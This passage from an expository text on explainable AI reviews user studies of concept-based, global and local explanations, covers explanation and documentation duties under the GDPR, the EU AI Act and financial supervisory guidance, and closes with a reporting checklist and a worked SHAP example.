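Concept-based explanations also require readers to recognise the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online workers in a separate part of their study of concept datasets. Each worker looked at ten photographs and marked which concepts from a list were present. An explanation for each of four scene classes converted these marks into a score, and the researchers took the highest-scoring class as the worker's prediction of the model's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

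| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The concepts had little or no advantage over the example images, and they took longer to use. The researchers also left out photographs where the explanation disagreed with the model, so these figures are probably higher than they would be in practice.

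The workers then chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each one matched the model. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. Their results don't show a sharp limit there, because workers were as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody attempted the task with 64. The better argument for a short list is that workers took less than 40% as long with 8 concepts as with 32.

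Published explanations are often long. Some methods for labelling neurons draw on 1,197 concepts, and a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of units. An analyst who shows readers only a few of these concepts or units should say how they were selected, because the selection determines what readers think the model uses.

### Global or local explanations for making decisions

Few recent studies compare global and local explanations directly on a task with a right answer. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loans or job applications with advice from an AI. Some saw a local explanation, which showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's advice on that case, and others saw a "model-centric" explanation. When the AI was right, the local explanation multiplied the odds of a correct decision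 by 1.46. In the fitted model, this raised the probability of a correct decision from about 49% to 59% when the AI also reported low confidence. High AI confidence had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.8.

This is weak evidence against global explanations. In the loan task, which had 146 of the participants, the "model-centric" explanations were rules from Anchors, a local method. When the AI is right, people decide correctly by accepting its advice, so an explanation that made them more compliant would also score well. When the AI was wrong and unsure, local explanations seemed to help people who dislike effortful thinking and to mislead people who enjoy it. That result comes from 133 decisions, and the published percentages don't match the fitted model, so it is not a sound basis for choosing explanations by personality.

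*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the advice alone, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the latter is not significantly different from zero. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. The analysis did not separate global from local explanations or include concept-based ones, so it can't show whether concepts work better than features.

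Whether a global explanation helps may depend on what else the reader can check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved understanding in some studies but only added to the workload in others. They tended to help with tasks such as judging the risk of reoffending, where people wanted to know the effect of each variable, but not when people could check the answer by reading a text. All of these studies looked at individual decisions, whereas analysts use global explanations mainly to debug or approve a model. The study by Kaur and colleagues is more relevant to that use, despite its age and small size.

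### Explaining a decision and documenting a model

A lender that refuses somebody a loan may have to explain the decision to that person and document the model for its regulator. A global explanation can be part of the documentation, but it is a poor explanation for the applicant. Suppose income ranks first in a credit model and missed payments rank tenth, because few applicants have missed any. The model might reject a person with a high income solely because of two missed payments. The ranking would point her to her income, even though it had counted in her favour.

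*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge explanations of credit decisions against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They considered the global SHAP plot misleading, hard for an average consumer to understand and unsuitable for exercising individual rights, and they criticised the lack of any reference to the customer's own case. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told lenders to give "specific and accurate reasons" for refusing credit, even when they use complex AI, according to *Explaining the unexplainable*, an opinion column in InvestmentNews.

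The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both kinds of duty. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers credit scoring, among other uses. Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation. Software that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device falls under Article 11 but not Article 86. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a bank or hospital has to check which ones already apply to it.

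A legal duty to explain doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Omar, Nahar and colleagues report in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (2025) that, even with current methods, developers still find it hard to design explanations that end users can understand.

Financial supervisors mostly deal with the documentation duty. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance on managing model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the guidance did not mention explainability, but it did require banks to document a model's assumptions and limits, have independent staff validate it and make sure that senior managers understand it well enough to challenge it. Deep neural networks may be unable to meet these requirements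 if they are read strictly. The guidance also required more scrutiny of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain will probably get a high risk rating.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models if they perform better and have adequate safeguards. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit its use to certain risks or set a minimum for the result. Under similar international guidance for insurance supervision, supervisors can make the use of a complex model conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, and insurers should consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

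That guidance also gives an example explanation for customers, in which driving history has a "40% impact" on a premium. The customer can't tell from this whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, or what the insurer compared it with. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual may suit a layperson better, such as telling a mortgage applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their debt had been 15% lower.

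A developer can build a model that makes summaries like these misleading, so an auditor needs access to the model and the data. Even the companies that use a model may not have this access. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. When a bank lacks this access, US supervisory guidance lets it rely more on benchmarks and on tests of how the output responds to changed inputs, while guidance from the United Arab Emirates treats a model that the bank doesn't fully understand as unfit for use.

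### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for local attributions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reader who doesn't know how the analyst made an explanation therefore can't tell what it means. Global explanations involve further choices, and a report on one should cover at least these items:

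- Object explained: name the model version, the output and its scale, and say whether the claim is about the model, the data or causes. A hospital that mistook the asthma rule in the pneumonia model for a causal effect would send high-risk patients home.
- Data and rows: say which rows the analyst explained, which served as background and whether the model was trained on them. Both the population and the comparison depend on this choice.
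- Missing features: say whether replacement values came from the marginal or the conditional distribution. Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, and marginal ones can depend on impossible combinations.
- Aggregation rule: say how the analyst combined the rows and any related columns. A mean absolute value can hide a large effect on a few people.
- Uncertainty: give an interval and say what it covers. An interval for one fitted model says nothing about what would happen if someone trained the model again.
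- Interactions checked: say which ones the analyst looked for and how. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a flat curve means no effect or two opposite effects.
- Concept examples: keep the positive and negative examples, and name the layer. The examples define the concept, and its label may not describe them well.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes putting an interpretation next to the chart, with a warning where the obvious reading would be wrong. For example, people may read a SHAP dependence plot as showing how the prediction changes with a feature. In the running model, $f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, when all three features are +1, changing $x_2$ to −1 lowers its SHAP value from 0.5 to −0.5. Someone reading the plot this way would conclude that the prediction falls by 1. It falls by 2, from 3 to 1, because the SHAP value of $x_3$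 also falls by 1.

A caption for the running model's importance chart could cover all the relevant items: "This chart shows mean absolute SHAP values for the model $f$, in units of its prediction. They describe the model and do not show what causes the outcome. The explained rows and the background are both the full set of eight possible rows, equally weighted. Values for missing features come from their marginal distribution. There is no sampling error, because these rows are the whole population. $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact, so the direction of each one's effect depends on the other's value."
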